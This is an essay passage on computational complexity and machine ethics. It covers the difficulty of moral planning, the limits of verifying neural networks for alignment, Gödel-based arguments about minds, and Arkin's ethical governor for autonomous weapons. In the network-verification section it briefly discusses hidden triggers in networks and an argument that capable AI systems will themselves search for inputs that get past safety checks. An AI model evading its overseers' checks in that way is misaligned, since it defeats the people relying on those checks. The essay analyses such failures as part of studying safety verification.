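A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Sorting n names is tractable, since even a slow method needs only about n<sup>2</sup> comparisons. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. An algorithm's running time usually means its worst-case time, which is its time on the slowest input of a given size, however rare that input is.

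NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has evidence that a program can check in a tractable number of steps. One example is whether a hospital can cover every shift next month without breaking any nurse's contract. A rota that does this proves the answer is yes, and it is quick to check, though it may be slow to find. In co-NP, every no answer has such evidence. For example, whether a plan is safe in all weather is a co-NP problem if a description of one storm is enough to show that the plan is unsafe.

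PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a tractable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and co-NP, because a program can check each possible piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. The terms co-NP-complete and PSPACE-complete are defined the same way for the classes co-NP and PSPACE. For example, deciding whether a program with n bits of memory will stop is PSPACE-complete. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If so, no tractable algorithm gets every case of an NP-hard problem right.

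### Finding the best combination

Jakob Stenseke introduces the subject in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* with a salad bar that has 30 ingredients. You could take everything you like, which needs only one decision per ingredient, but some of your choices might not go together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, you would have to consider all 1,073,741,823 combinations (2<sup>30</sup> − 1). At one a second, this would take 34 years. A computer that judged a billion a second would need about a second for 30 ingredients, 13 days for 50 and 37 years for 60. Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, but a computer this fast would need that long only for about 90.

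Moral choices can require comparing combinations of actions, because one action can change the value of another. A well and a latrine each improve a village, but not if the latrine drains into the well. The number of possibilities grows even faster if the order of actions matters. Ten possible actions make 1,023 combinations but 9,864,100 ordered plans, even if no action is repeated.

Stenseke imagines an oracle that gives the value of any combination, and he allows these values to follow no pattern. A planner would then have to check every combination, because the last one could be the best. But real values usually have some pattern. Suppose 60 villages lie along a river, and the value of a latrine in each depends only on whether the next village upstream has one. A planner can work downstream and keep only two plans at each village: the best one with a latrine there and the best one without.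 This takes four sums per village, or about 240 in all, whereas trying every combination would take 37 years. If any project may clash with any other, though, the problem is NP-hard again.

Predicting the consequences of each action can be just as hard. Stenseke describes a network of eight yes-or-no facts, in which holidays and rain affect how many staff are at a station, how stressed they are and whether a trolley runs away. Computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. The problem becomes tractable if the facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before.

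Planning a fixed number of steps ahead is PSPACE-complete for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. If there is no limit to how far ahead the agent must plan, finding the best policy is undecidable.

### Judging a plan

These results suggest that consequence-based theories need more computation than rule-based ones, but the evidence is mixed. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of three theories, and analysed how long it takes to satisfy that condition. In this analysis, hedonism was the least complex, and consequentialism and deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, were equally complex.

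In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel asked how hard it is to judge a finished plan by each of six moral principles, and found that the difficulty differed greatly from one principle to another. In their model, a plan is a series of actions leading to a final state, and a programmer has given every action and fact a number for how good or bad it is.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Judging it is |
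|---|---|---|
| Deontology | it contains no bad action | possible in linear time |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not have prevented any harm in the final state | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to a goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it contains no bad action, has a good goal and no bad ones, uses no harm as a means, and does more good than harm | co-NP-complete |
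| Utilitarianism | no plan could reach a better final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's First Law | no other plan would have prevented any harm in the final state | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological test is quick because the program only has to read one number per action. The second test is slower because harms can have more than one cause. Suppose a plan gives a patient two doses of a drug, and either dose is enough to cause a rash. The rash is prevented only if both doses are left out, so a program that left out one action at a time would miss that the doses caused it. A plan of 40 actions has more than a trillion sets of actions that could be left out.

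Lindner and colleagues prove that no tractable method avoids this search if P and NP differ. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and turn the formula into a plan. Each of the first steps makes one variable true, so leaving out a step leaves that variable false. A later step removes a harm if the formula is then true, and the last step brings the harm back. Leaving out the last step and some of the first ones could have prevented the harm only if some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies the formula. The plan therefore breaks the do-no-harm principle exactly when the formula can be true.

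A utilitarian has to compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done, and a better outcome may take an enormous number of steps to reach. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, moving a pile of n discs takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. A critic who knew of a better plan might need centuries to write it down, so the evidence against a plan may be too long to check. This is why the problem is probably harder than anything in co-NP.

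Asimov's law also sometimes forbids every option, so no computer could obey it perfectly. In the standard trolley problem, where pulling a lever kills one person and saves five, the law permits neither pulling the lever nor leaving it alone, because each choice allows a death that the other would have prevented.

Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, describe the results of Reynolds and of Lindner and colleagues as conflicting. According to them, Reynolds found that consequentialism and deontology both take exponential time in the worst case. For consequentialism, this is compatible with Lindner and colleagues' result, because any problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time. The two studies disagree about deontology, probably mostly because they count different things as part of the task.

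Lindner and colleagues supply the moral label of every action as an input. In one of their examples, the only way to stop a trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge, and the programmer has already labelled pushing as bad. A follower of Kant would have to work out that it is bad by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle, and the linear time bound doesn't include that work. The bound also applies only to judging an existing plan. A machine can always pass the deontological test by doing nothing, but if it has to reach a goal using only permissible actions, it faces an ordinary planning problem, and planning is PSPACE-complete even if every action is permissible.

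Stenseke similarly argues that whether deontology is less complex has no simple answer, and that the common belief that it is less complex is often false. For example, a very simple version of the Golden Rule is quick to apply. The machine checks each possible action against a list of what it would like others to do to it. But under this rule, somebody who loves surprise parties would throw one for a colleague who dreads them, and finding out what the colleague wants takes more work.

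### Storing the answers as rules

Rules can save time once somebody has worked them out. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this with three small programs in a simulated world of ten situations. Each situation offered several actions, with random values between −40 and 40 that the programs could discover only by acting. The first program tried every action, then searched the results for the best one each time a situation came up. The second repeated any action that had turned out to have a positive value. The third searched like the first, but stored the best action it found as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y".

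Over 300 decisions, the program that accepted any positive value was much faster than the first program but got worse results. The program with stored rules did as well as the first in a twentieth of the computing steps.

Stenseke and Balkenius present the third program as a hybrid of consequentialism and deontology. I think the saving comes from remembering an earlier answer, which a consequentialist can also do. The saving also depends on the world they built, where the same ten situations kept coming back and their values never changed, so an old answer stayed right. The programs could also try an action worth −40 to see what happened, which a surgical robot can't do.

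Looking up moral judgements in a table of stored answers saves time but uses more memory. If 50 yes-or-no facts matter to a decision, a complete table needs more than 10<sup>15</sup> entries. Most useful rules are much shorter because they ignore nearly all the facts, which makes them quick to apply but also means they sometimes give the wrong answer.

### Checking neural networks

Certifying a machine can also take a long time. Many neural networks, called ReLU networks, consist of units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit is active when its total is positive, so a network with n units has up to 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of active units. Within one pattern, the network's output is a linear formula that is easy to check, but there may be too many patterns to check them all.

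*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists the complexity of many such checks. Deciding whether some input leads to a given bad output is NP-complete, and several problems that ask whether a property holds for all inputs are co-NP-complete. One version of the search for a hidden trigger that works on every input belongs to a class that contains both NP and co-NP and is probably larger.

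In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses results of this kind to argue that no method of checking AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable, though a method can have any two of these properties. Checking is undecidable for networks that can simulate any Turing machine. Agarwal accepts that the language models in use today cannot do this, because they work with limited precision and can take in only a limited amount of text. The limit for these models is the time that checking takes.

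Agarwal's second argument is meant to hold even if P equals NP. For example, a system might have one adjustable number θ between 0 and 1, answer 1 for any input above θ and 0 otherwise, and count as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those two numbers. However many inputs a checker tries, there will be gaps between them, and an aligned and a misaligned system could differ only on inputs inside such a gap. Agarwal concludes that a sound and tractable checker must reject some aligned systems.

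This is true of a checker that can only try inputs, such as a customer who uses a company's model over the internet. A checker with access to the system can read θ and compare it with 0.05. It can also read the weights of a larger network, and if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could use the weights of a ReLU network to answer many questions about it without running any tests.

Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A standard sound checker, which follows the range of possible values through the network, could certify regions covering up to 49% of the square but not 64% or more. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the theory, but a network this small is easy to check completely. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide the square into at most 529 pieces. The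 output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value is at a corner, and a program can check every corner in a moment. The experiment therefore shows the weakness of one quick method. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may not have been at least 0.5 throughout the square.

Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is co-NP-complete. For any logical formula with m variables, one can build a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2<sup>m</sup> inputs, and deciding whether a formula is always true is co-NP-complete.

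The proof still works if we tolerate some failures, but only if the tolerated rate is below 2<sup>−m</sup>, the rate that a single bad input would produce. A tolerance of one failure in a billion is that low only for simple systems, whose inputs have fewer than 30 bits, and a computer that runs a billion tests a second can try all of those inputs in under a second. Yao is wrong to write that this tolerance is low enough for any sufficiently complex system. For longer inputs the proof doesn't apply to this tolerance, and three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

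Random tests are much less reassuring if somebody is looking for the bad input. Yao argues that capable AI systems will look for it themselves, because they search for whatever serves their goals. Yao's argument is a good reason to want proofs as well as tests, but it doesn't show that a proof about any particular system would be hard to find.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites both Agarwal and Yao, and accepts that a problem that is hard in the worst case may have restricted versions that are not. But Großmann objects to settling for approximate safety, because rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a billion uses will fail about once a day if people use it a billion times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failure is, which could range from a rude remark to a fatal dose.

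### Whether a perfect moral machine is impossible

Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible rests on intractability as well as on undecidable logics. Intractability alone shows only that, if P and NP differ, no machine can always find the best option in a tractable number of steps, however many options there are. A machine with enough time could still find it by trying every combination. With 20 projects to choose from, a fast computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations in a thousandth of a second. With 100 projects, it could not try them all in any practical amount of time, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more projects in the same time.

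Many intractable problems have tractable approximations. Suppose an agency can afford ten clinics and wants as many people as possible to live within an hour's walk of one. Finding the best ten sites is NP-hard. The agency could instead choose the site that reaches the most people, then the one that reaches the most people not yet covered, and so on. This quick method always reaches at least 63% as many people as the best plan, and often does much better.

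Stenseke doubts that approximation solves the moral problem, because a solution that meets the guarantee may still be far from the best, and somebody has to decide how far is acceptable. If the best plan would reach 100,000 people, the agency's plan could reach 37,000 fewer and still meet the guarantee. Even if morality only requires a plan that is good enough, the problem doesn't always become easier, since deciding whether any ten sites would reach at least 90,000 people is NP-complete.

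For some problems, even a rough approximation is intractable. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any child left alone may get into mischief. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that in problems with this structure, it is PSPACE-hard even to determine whether the best possible reward is greater than zero. Any method that guaranteed a fixed share of the best reward, however small, would have to determine this too. Kindergartens can still function because staff aren't expected to keep mischief to the lowest possible level.

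Typical cases can also be much easier than the worst. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors with each other, usually in groups of two or three pairs so that the operations can take place at the same time. In 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved that finding the largest number of transplants under such a limit is NP-hard. They also wrote a program that found the best solution for simulated exchanges with 10,000 patients. A machine can therefore find the best set of swaps in the cases that are likely to arise, even though the general problem is intractable.

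A moral theory can also set the standard for right action without being the method people use to decide. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all understood utilitarianism this way. He asks what the point of a theory is if it can't inform decisions, but a standard can inform them indirectly. The agency could test several rules of thumb on small problems, where a computer can find the best sites by trying every option, and then use the most successful rule on large ones. That rule may not do best on the large problems, but the tests give some evidence for choosing it.

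Stenseke also suggests that if people's moral thinking has to be tractable, that could limit the problems we can reasonably expect a theory's followers to solve. This fits badly with his conclusion about machines. If "ought" implies "can", a machine has no duty to solve an intractable problem, just as the railway's robot had no duty to judge every engineer correctly. What an agent ought to do would then depend partly on its computing power. An agency with a large computer might have a duty to look for better clinic sites than a village nurse could find with a map and pencil. Similarly, a hospital with a scanner ought to find tumours that a country doctor would miss.

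## Whether human judgement escapes these limits

Limits of time and memory affect people at least as much as computers. The undecidability theorems give a reason to prefer human judgement only if people can do something that no algorithm can, and the papers that use these theorems to argue against moral judgement by machines do little to show this.

Englert and colleagues make no claim about the human guard in the switch case, and they leave open whether people can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. So their theorem gives no reason to prefer the guard to the robot.

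Passamonti thinks people have an advantage because the drone's human operator, or a senior officer nearby, would always reach a new decision. He gives no argument for this, and people sometimes freeze or hesitate until it is too late. His test for moral agency requires a decision in the time available, so an operator who froze once would fail it. He also assumes that a Turing machine could reason morally, and that people and machines could use the same process. If the operator reasons by such a process, any conclusion he draws about machines from the halting problem applies to her too.

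The human guard could judge every engineer correctly only if the guard could tell whether any given program stops. Nobody has shown this ability, and volunteers took two years to settle even the five-state machines. Some philosophers nevertheless argue that the human mind can do something no machine can.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known version comes from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

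1. A machine has a fixed stock of starting assumptions and types of operation. We can write these down as axioms and inference rules, so whatever the machine can assert about arithmetic is a theorem of some formal system.
2. If the system contains enough arithmetic, we can construct a sentence in it that amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in this system."
3. If the system proved this sentence, it could also check that proof and so prove that the sentence is false. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove it.
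4. The sentence is then true, because it states only that the system doesn't prove it. A person can follow this reasoning and see that it is true, but the machine can't assert it.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, and the same holds for any other machine.

Adding the unprovable sentence to the machine's axioms produces a different machine, which has another unprovable sentence. Even a machine programmed to keep adding such sentences forever would have one it could not prove. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine and Lucas then finds a sentence it cannot prove.

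Even if Lucas is right, very little follows for ethics. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who outdoes a machine in this way has outdone only that one machine. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. But the case for leaving moral decisions to people requires them to be superior. If Ann's promise to Ben concerned the equation that matches the machine's unprovable sentence, Lucas could see that she owed nothing, but the machine could never prove it. People would have a real advantage in that case, but it would arise only if somebody contrived it. Lucas himself calls the question the machine can't answer "niggling, even trivial", and he doesn't claim that people can settle every question of this kind.

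### Knowing that we are consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the system can prove this conditional too. To go further than the system, Lucas has to know that it is consistent. This may be easy for a short list of axioms. But a program that reproduced a mathematician's thinking might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it would ever contradict itself.

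Lucas replies that his opponent offers the machine as a model of the mind, so the machine is consistent if we are. He thinks we must assume that we are consistent, because thought would otherwise be impossible. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* observes that having to assume we are consistent doesn't make us so.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people won't say just anything, and they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. He wrote that their inconsistencies are mistakes, not "set policies". This is a good reply to the idea that we are openly inconsistent, but a contradiction can stay hidden for years. Gottlob Frege built a system of logic on principles he thought obvious, and learned that they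 were inconsistent only when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Lucas says that we would rebuild our mathematics if arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent. But a machine could also revise its axioms, and we would then need to know that its revisions led to a consistent system.

C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while the rest of us can see that it is true and say so. This hardly shows that our minds are of a different kind from his. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, goes further, with theorems that imply Lucas's arithmetic is inconsistent. He concludes that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind is not a machine.

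### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose made the argument famous in two books. Penrose (1996) defends a more careful conclusion, that mathematicians don't discover truths with an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning one that yields only truths. Chalmers accepts this. If our reasoning is a sound algorithm, we should expect from Gödel's second theorem that we couldn't prove it sound. We might still be using a sound algorithm without being able to recognise it as sound.

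Penrose has a further argument against this possibility. Suppose a mathematician considers the hypothesis that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to her. She trusts her methods, so on this hypothesis F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the hypothesis added as an axiom. The unprovable sentence that Gödel's method constructs for F′ must then be true. But she has just derived that sentence from the hypothesis by methods she accepts, so F′ should be able to prove it. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no formal system captures all her methods of proof.

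Chalmers thinks her mistake is being certain that she is sound, and that this certainty leads to a contradiction even if her mind isn't a machine. Let G be a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe G." She can see that if she believed G, she would believe something false. If she is certain that her beliefs are sound, she will conclude that she doesn't believe G. But that conclusion is G, so she now believes G.

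Penrose replies that the argument should cover only claims that a particular program never stops, and G isn't one of these. With this restriction, a being with an oracle for the halting problem could trust its own judgement without contradiction. He is right about that, but it doesn't show that people are such beings. If a mathematician is consistent and her methods are computable, she can't prove that her judgements about which programs never stop are all correct. Penrose needs her certainty that they are to be knowledge, and somebody who thinks the mind is a machine has no reason to grant that.

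Penrose accepts that we might be using an algorithm we can't know to be sound, but he finds this implausible. Such an algorithm would have to handle subtle questions that go beyond the usual axioms of set theory. Our remote ancestors didn't need to answer such questions to survive, and he finds it very hard to see how natural selection or AI developers could have produced the algorithm.

In 2026, AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics. This weakens Penrose's argument from implausibility, because training produced programs that do advanced mathematics although nobody wrote out their methods as rules. It doesn't refute his main claim, which is about truths outside any system that we could know to be sound. When a proof checker accepts a machine's proof, the result is a theorem of the checker's formal system, however hard it was to find. Penrose's hypothetical algorithm would also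 have to be sound and reach every truth of the relevant kind that people could in principle reach, and a long list of difficult theorems doesn't show that a program meets either condition.

The proofs don't show that people have an advantage over machines outside the formal system either. A machine, like a person, can follow Gödel's reasoning and add the assumption that the system is consistent. In both cases we would want a reason to trust that assumption.

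### Gödel's disjunction and Turing's reply

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) quotes his remark that both might be true. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines and that no such unsolvable problems exist. But he accepted that his theorems left open the possibility that the mind is equivalent to a finite machine that is "unable to understand completely its own functioning", a remark quoted in *The Code of Mathematics* (2018).

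If there are equations that no human mind could settle, Ann could make a promise about one of them, and nobody could establish that she owed nothing. If there are none, people could in principle settle all her promises, though perhaps not within her lifetime. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* reports a consensus that Gödel proved his either-or claim, but finds no compelling evidence for or against either half. Avron (2020) doubts there is a consensus even on the either-or claim, and lists six critics of that claim.

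Turing had already questioned the comparison between mathematicians and machines in a 1947 lecture. A machine that has to determine without error which formulas of a logical system are provable must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician, one might think, would look for new methods and eventually decide. Turing objected that mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and we give them another chance. A machine could also answer every question if we allowed it some mistakes. He summed up the theorems by saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but they place no limit on how much intelligence a fallible machine could show.

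Fallible machines still can't solve the halting problem, but a machine that may change its answers can eventually settle on the right one for every program. It first answers "runs forever", then runs the program and changes its answer if the program stops. However, nobody can tell whether an answer of "runs forever" is final. A robot that treated each engineer's software as harmless until it found a harmful input would likewise end up with the right verdict on every engineer, but perhaps long after an accident.

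Lucas argues that Gödel's theorem still applies to a machine that corrects its own mistakes. He is right if the machine works towards a consistent body of theorems that a program can list. But people also make moral judgements they later withdraw, so a machine doesn't have to be infallible to judge as well as they do.

### What people might still do better

Even if the theorems don't give people an advantage, people may have one because they can answer for what they do. A doctor who made a bad decision can explain herself, feel remorse and make amends. Englert and colleagues mention a view they associate with Kant, that responsibility requires a free choice between several possibilities, which they say rules out deterministic behaviour. Lucas hoped that refuting mechanism would make room for such freedom. But an action doesn't become more someone's own because no algorithm could have predicted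 it, since a random twitch can be unpredictable too. People can also take responsibility without making every decision themselves. If a machine calculates doses more accurately than the doctor, she can answer for her choice to use it, though this may be difficult if she can't tell when it is unreliable.

We also care why people act as they do. The philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a hospital patient who learns that his friend visited only out of duty. The visit is worth much less to him after that. A machine might do everything a friend would do and still not care about the patient. This is a strong reason not to replace friends with machines, but a weaker reason to have a person rather than a machine allocate donated kidneys, because the patients mainly need the allocation to be fair. Motives also help us predict behaviour. Someone who is kind because she cares about other people will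 probably be kind in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a machine that has only learned to copy kind behaviour may not be.

A person can refuse an order. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the villagers. A program can also reject any command that breaks a rule it can check. But whoever controls the software may be able to remove that rule from every copy overnight, while a government that wants soldiers to commit a massacre has to persuade or frighten many separate people. It is uncertain how much protection this gives. Many soldiers at My Lai obeyed, and in Stanley Milgram's first published experiment on obedience, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest setting on a machine they believed was giving electric shocks. Developers could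 also make a machine's rules harder to remove, for example by requiring several independent bodies to approve any change.

People and machines also make different kinds of mistakes. Englert and colleagues note that robots are free of human failings such as bias, rage and the desire for revenge, though a program can learn bias from its training data. But every copy of a program has the same faults. The villainess could defeat the railway's robot by putting a copy of its checking program in her software. She can't copy the guard's brain, though she could still deceive the guard in ordinary ways.

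These differences are a better argument for combining people and machines than for relying on people alone. Suppose the guard and the robot each miss one dangerous control unit in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated and the railway rejects any unit that either of them distrusts, only about one dangerous unit in 400 will get through, whereas two identical robots would still let through one in 20. The railway would also reject more harmless units. The guard would have to judge each unit before seeing the robot's verdict, because if she copied it, she would miss every dangerous unit that the robot missed.

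## What a weapon must compute before it fires

Some promoters of autonomous weapons hope to program the Geneva Conventions into them. The main rules on attacks are in a later treaty, *Protocol 1 Additional to the Geneva Conventions* (1977). These rules bind the people who plan or decide on an attack, not the weapon. But if nobody chooses the individual target, those people can obey the rules only by using a weapon whose program makes the necessary judgements. The United States never ratified the treaty, though it accepts the rules on distinction and proportionality as customary law.

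### Three rules for an attack

Article 48 states the rule of distinction. Armed forces must "at all times distinguish" civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51(5)(b) states the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

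Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and give a warning if circumstances permit. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that unintended harm to civilians can be lawful only if the attackers took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

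Each rule has a part that engineers can program, a part that depends on uncertain facts, and a part for which there is no agreed measure.

| Rule | A program can | Sensors or reports must show | No agreed measure for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | reject any target on a list of hospitals | whether a man is carrying a rifle or a spade | how much doubt should prevent an attack |
| Proportionality | calculate which buildings a blast would damage | how many people are inside them | how many civilian deaths are excessive |
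| Precautions | pick the least harmful of the listed options | whether civilians have arrived since the last check | how much risk soldiers should run to spare civilians |

Distinction is easiest when everybody on one side wears a uniform. The Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An aircraft's program may therefore have to determine whether a man digging beside a road is burying a bomb or clearing a drain. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the person's intentions, which a robot could not do. But soldiers also have to infer intentions from behaviour, and a program might learn to do the same, though not necessarily well.

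Attackers who doubt whether someone is a civilian must presume that the person is one. This presumption is easy to program as a default, but somebody has to choose the level of certainty at which the doubt ends.

Proportionality is harder because it compares unlike things. Suppose an enemy moves ammunition over a bridge, and a bomb that destroyed the bridge would probably kill four people in a house beside it. Two careful commanders could agree on these facts but disagree about whether four deaths are excessive. If neither is mistaken, there is no single right verdict for a program to compute. Other cases are clear, since nobody could justify destroying a full hospital to kill one sniper. A program could be tested on the clear cases, but it would be hard to say what counted as an error in cases like the bridge.

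The rule on precautions can pose a difficult computing problem. With 20 weapons and 20 targets, there are about 10<sup>26</sup> ways to assign each weapon to a target, and finding the best assignment is NP-hard in general. But the rule requires only what is feasible, so attackers don't break it merely by missing the best assignment. They may have a duty to search longer if they have an hour than if they have ten seconds.

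### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to program these rules is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed in the late 2000s with US Army funding. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it blocks the attack unless the attack passes a series of checks.

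Its inputs are the proposed attack, information from a military network, the sensor system's label for the target, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain that label is. It also receives two sets of constraints. One represents the laws of war, and changing it requires two-key permission. The other represents the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each constraint forbids or requires an attack under a stated condition. For example, one forbids an attack if the system has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

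The governor then works as follows:

1. It considers an attack only if people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. If the certainty of the target's label is below the threshold set for the mission, it blocks the attack.
3. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. If no constraint requires an attack, it blocks the attack.
5. Otherwise it takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would destroy the target with the least "carnage", an estimate of casualties and damage to buildings. It rejects any position that would break a prohibition.
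6. If the carnage is still too high for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

The halting problem doesn't affect this design. The constraints use only "and", "or" and "not", and there are finitely many weapons and positions to try, so the procedure always ends. Its default is the opposite of the one that made Passamonti's drone kill the civilians.

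For step 6, the prototype used a table with five levels of military importance. It allowed no harm to civilians or their property at level 1, low harm at level 2, medium harm at levels 3 and 4, and high harm at level 5. The designers called these values hypothetical. People would have to supply the real ones, so the program would apply somebody's view of what is excessive instead of working it out itself. If "high" has no upper limit, the table would also allow any number of civilian deaths for a target at level 5, which Article 51 forbids.

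Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft whose controller proposed to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral because the cemetery they were in counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would damage neither building, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

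The program chose the bomb because its search starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that passes. In the designers' example data, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could injure civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could injure civilians up to 20 feet away. The aircraft carried four of these missiles, which together would have had a 59% chance if their results were independent. The program did not assess whether a commander should accept the lower chance to spare the taxi, which is a question about precautions.

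The demonstrations showed that the governor applied its rules to the facts the simulation supplied. One of those facts was that the people in the cemetery were enemy soldiers, although a real funeral would probably include civilians. The designers acknowledged that accurate identification of targets was a major assumption of their research. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use his design.

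### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's reply

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objects that the governor relies entirely on information from systems that other people had yet to develop, and that by itself it couldn't distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". The prototype included a simple logic interpreter, so he isn't quite right that the governor has no inference engine, but the interpreter couldn't do the common-sense reasoning he thinks the rules require.

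His example of weak discrimination is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a list of friendly ones and dives at the source if there is no match. It can't distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey argues that a computer can carry out only procedures that somebody can write in a programming language, and that no definition of a civilian is precise enough to translate into code. A neural network can learn without a written definition, but it needs correctly labelled examples. These are easy to supply for uniforms but may not exist for a man in ordinary clothes, because nobody can tell from the picture alone whether he is a fighter.

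He also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon to do less harm. The US military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". Near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the number killed to 50. The hard problem is whether to attack there at all. Arkin's governor searches for a solution to the easy problem but looks up the answer to the hard one in the table.

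Sharkey calls the hard problem a subjective human decision. This is a weak reason to think machines would decide badly, because if the decision is entirely subjective, a machine can't get it wrong. His stronger reason for leaving the decision to commanders is that they can be held accountable.

Arkin's design also has a variable called "guilt", which rises each time people report a violation and disables the weapon when it reaches a limit. Sharkey compares it to a thermostat and suggests the more neutral name "weapons disabler". He fears that words such as "guilt" and "compassion" will lead politicians to overestimate these machines. Such a switch could still be useful under a plainer name.

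Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, answers critics in general and doesn't mention Sharkey. He thinks robots should be judged against how well soldiers obey the law, and soldiers' record is poor. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no anger or fear. People under stress also tend to ignore information that contradicts what they expect. Arkin's example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's data showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

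Arkin accepts that it is profoundly difficult to recognise targets and to tell when people are wounded or have surrendered. He describes his laboratory's work as "baby-steps". He expects robots to do better than soldiers only in narrow situations in wars between states, and "not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until robots meet international standards.

So both men thought the machines of the time couldn't follow the rules, and they disagreed mainly about whether later ones could. Undecidability doesn't settle this disagreement, because a robot could obey the law more often than soldiers do and still make mistakes. But the advantages Arkin lists are reasons to hope for such a robot and aren't measured results. Some also depend on the robot's owners. A robot that doesn't fear death can wait until it is sure of a target, but a commander who doesn't want to lose an expensive machine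 may have it programmed to shoot sooner.

### The convoy

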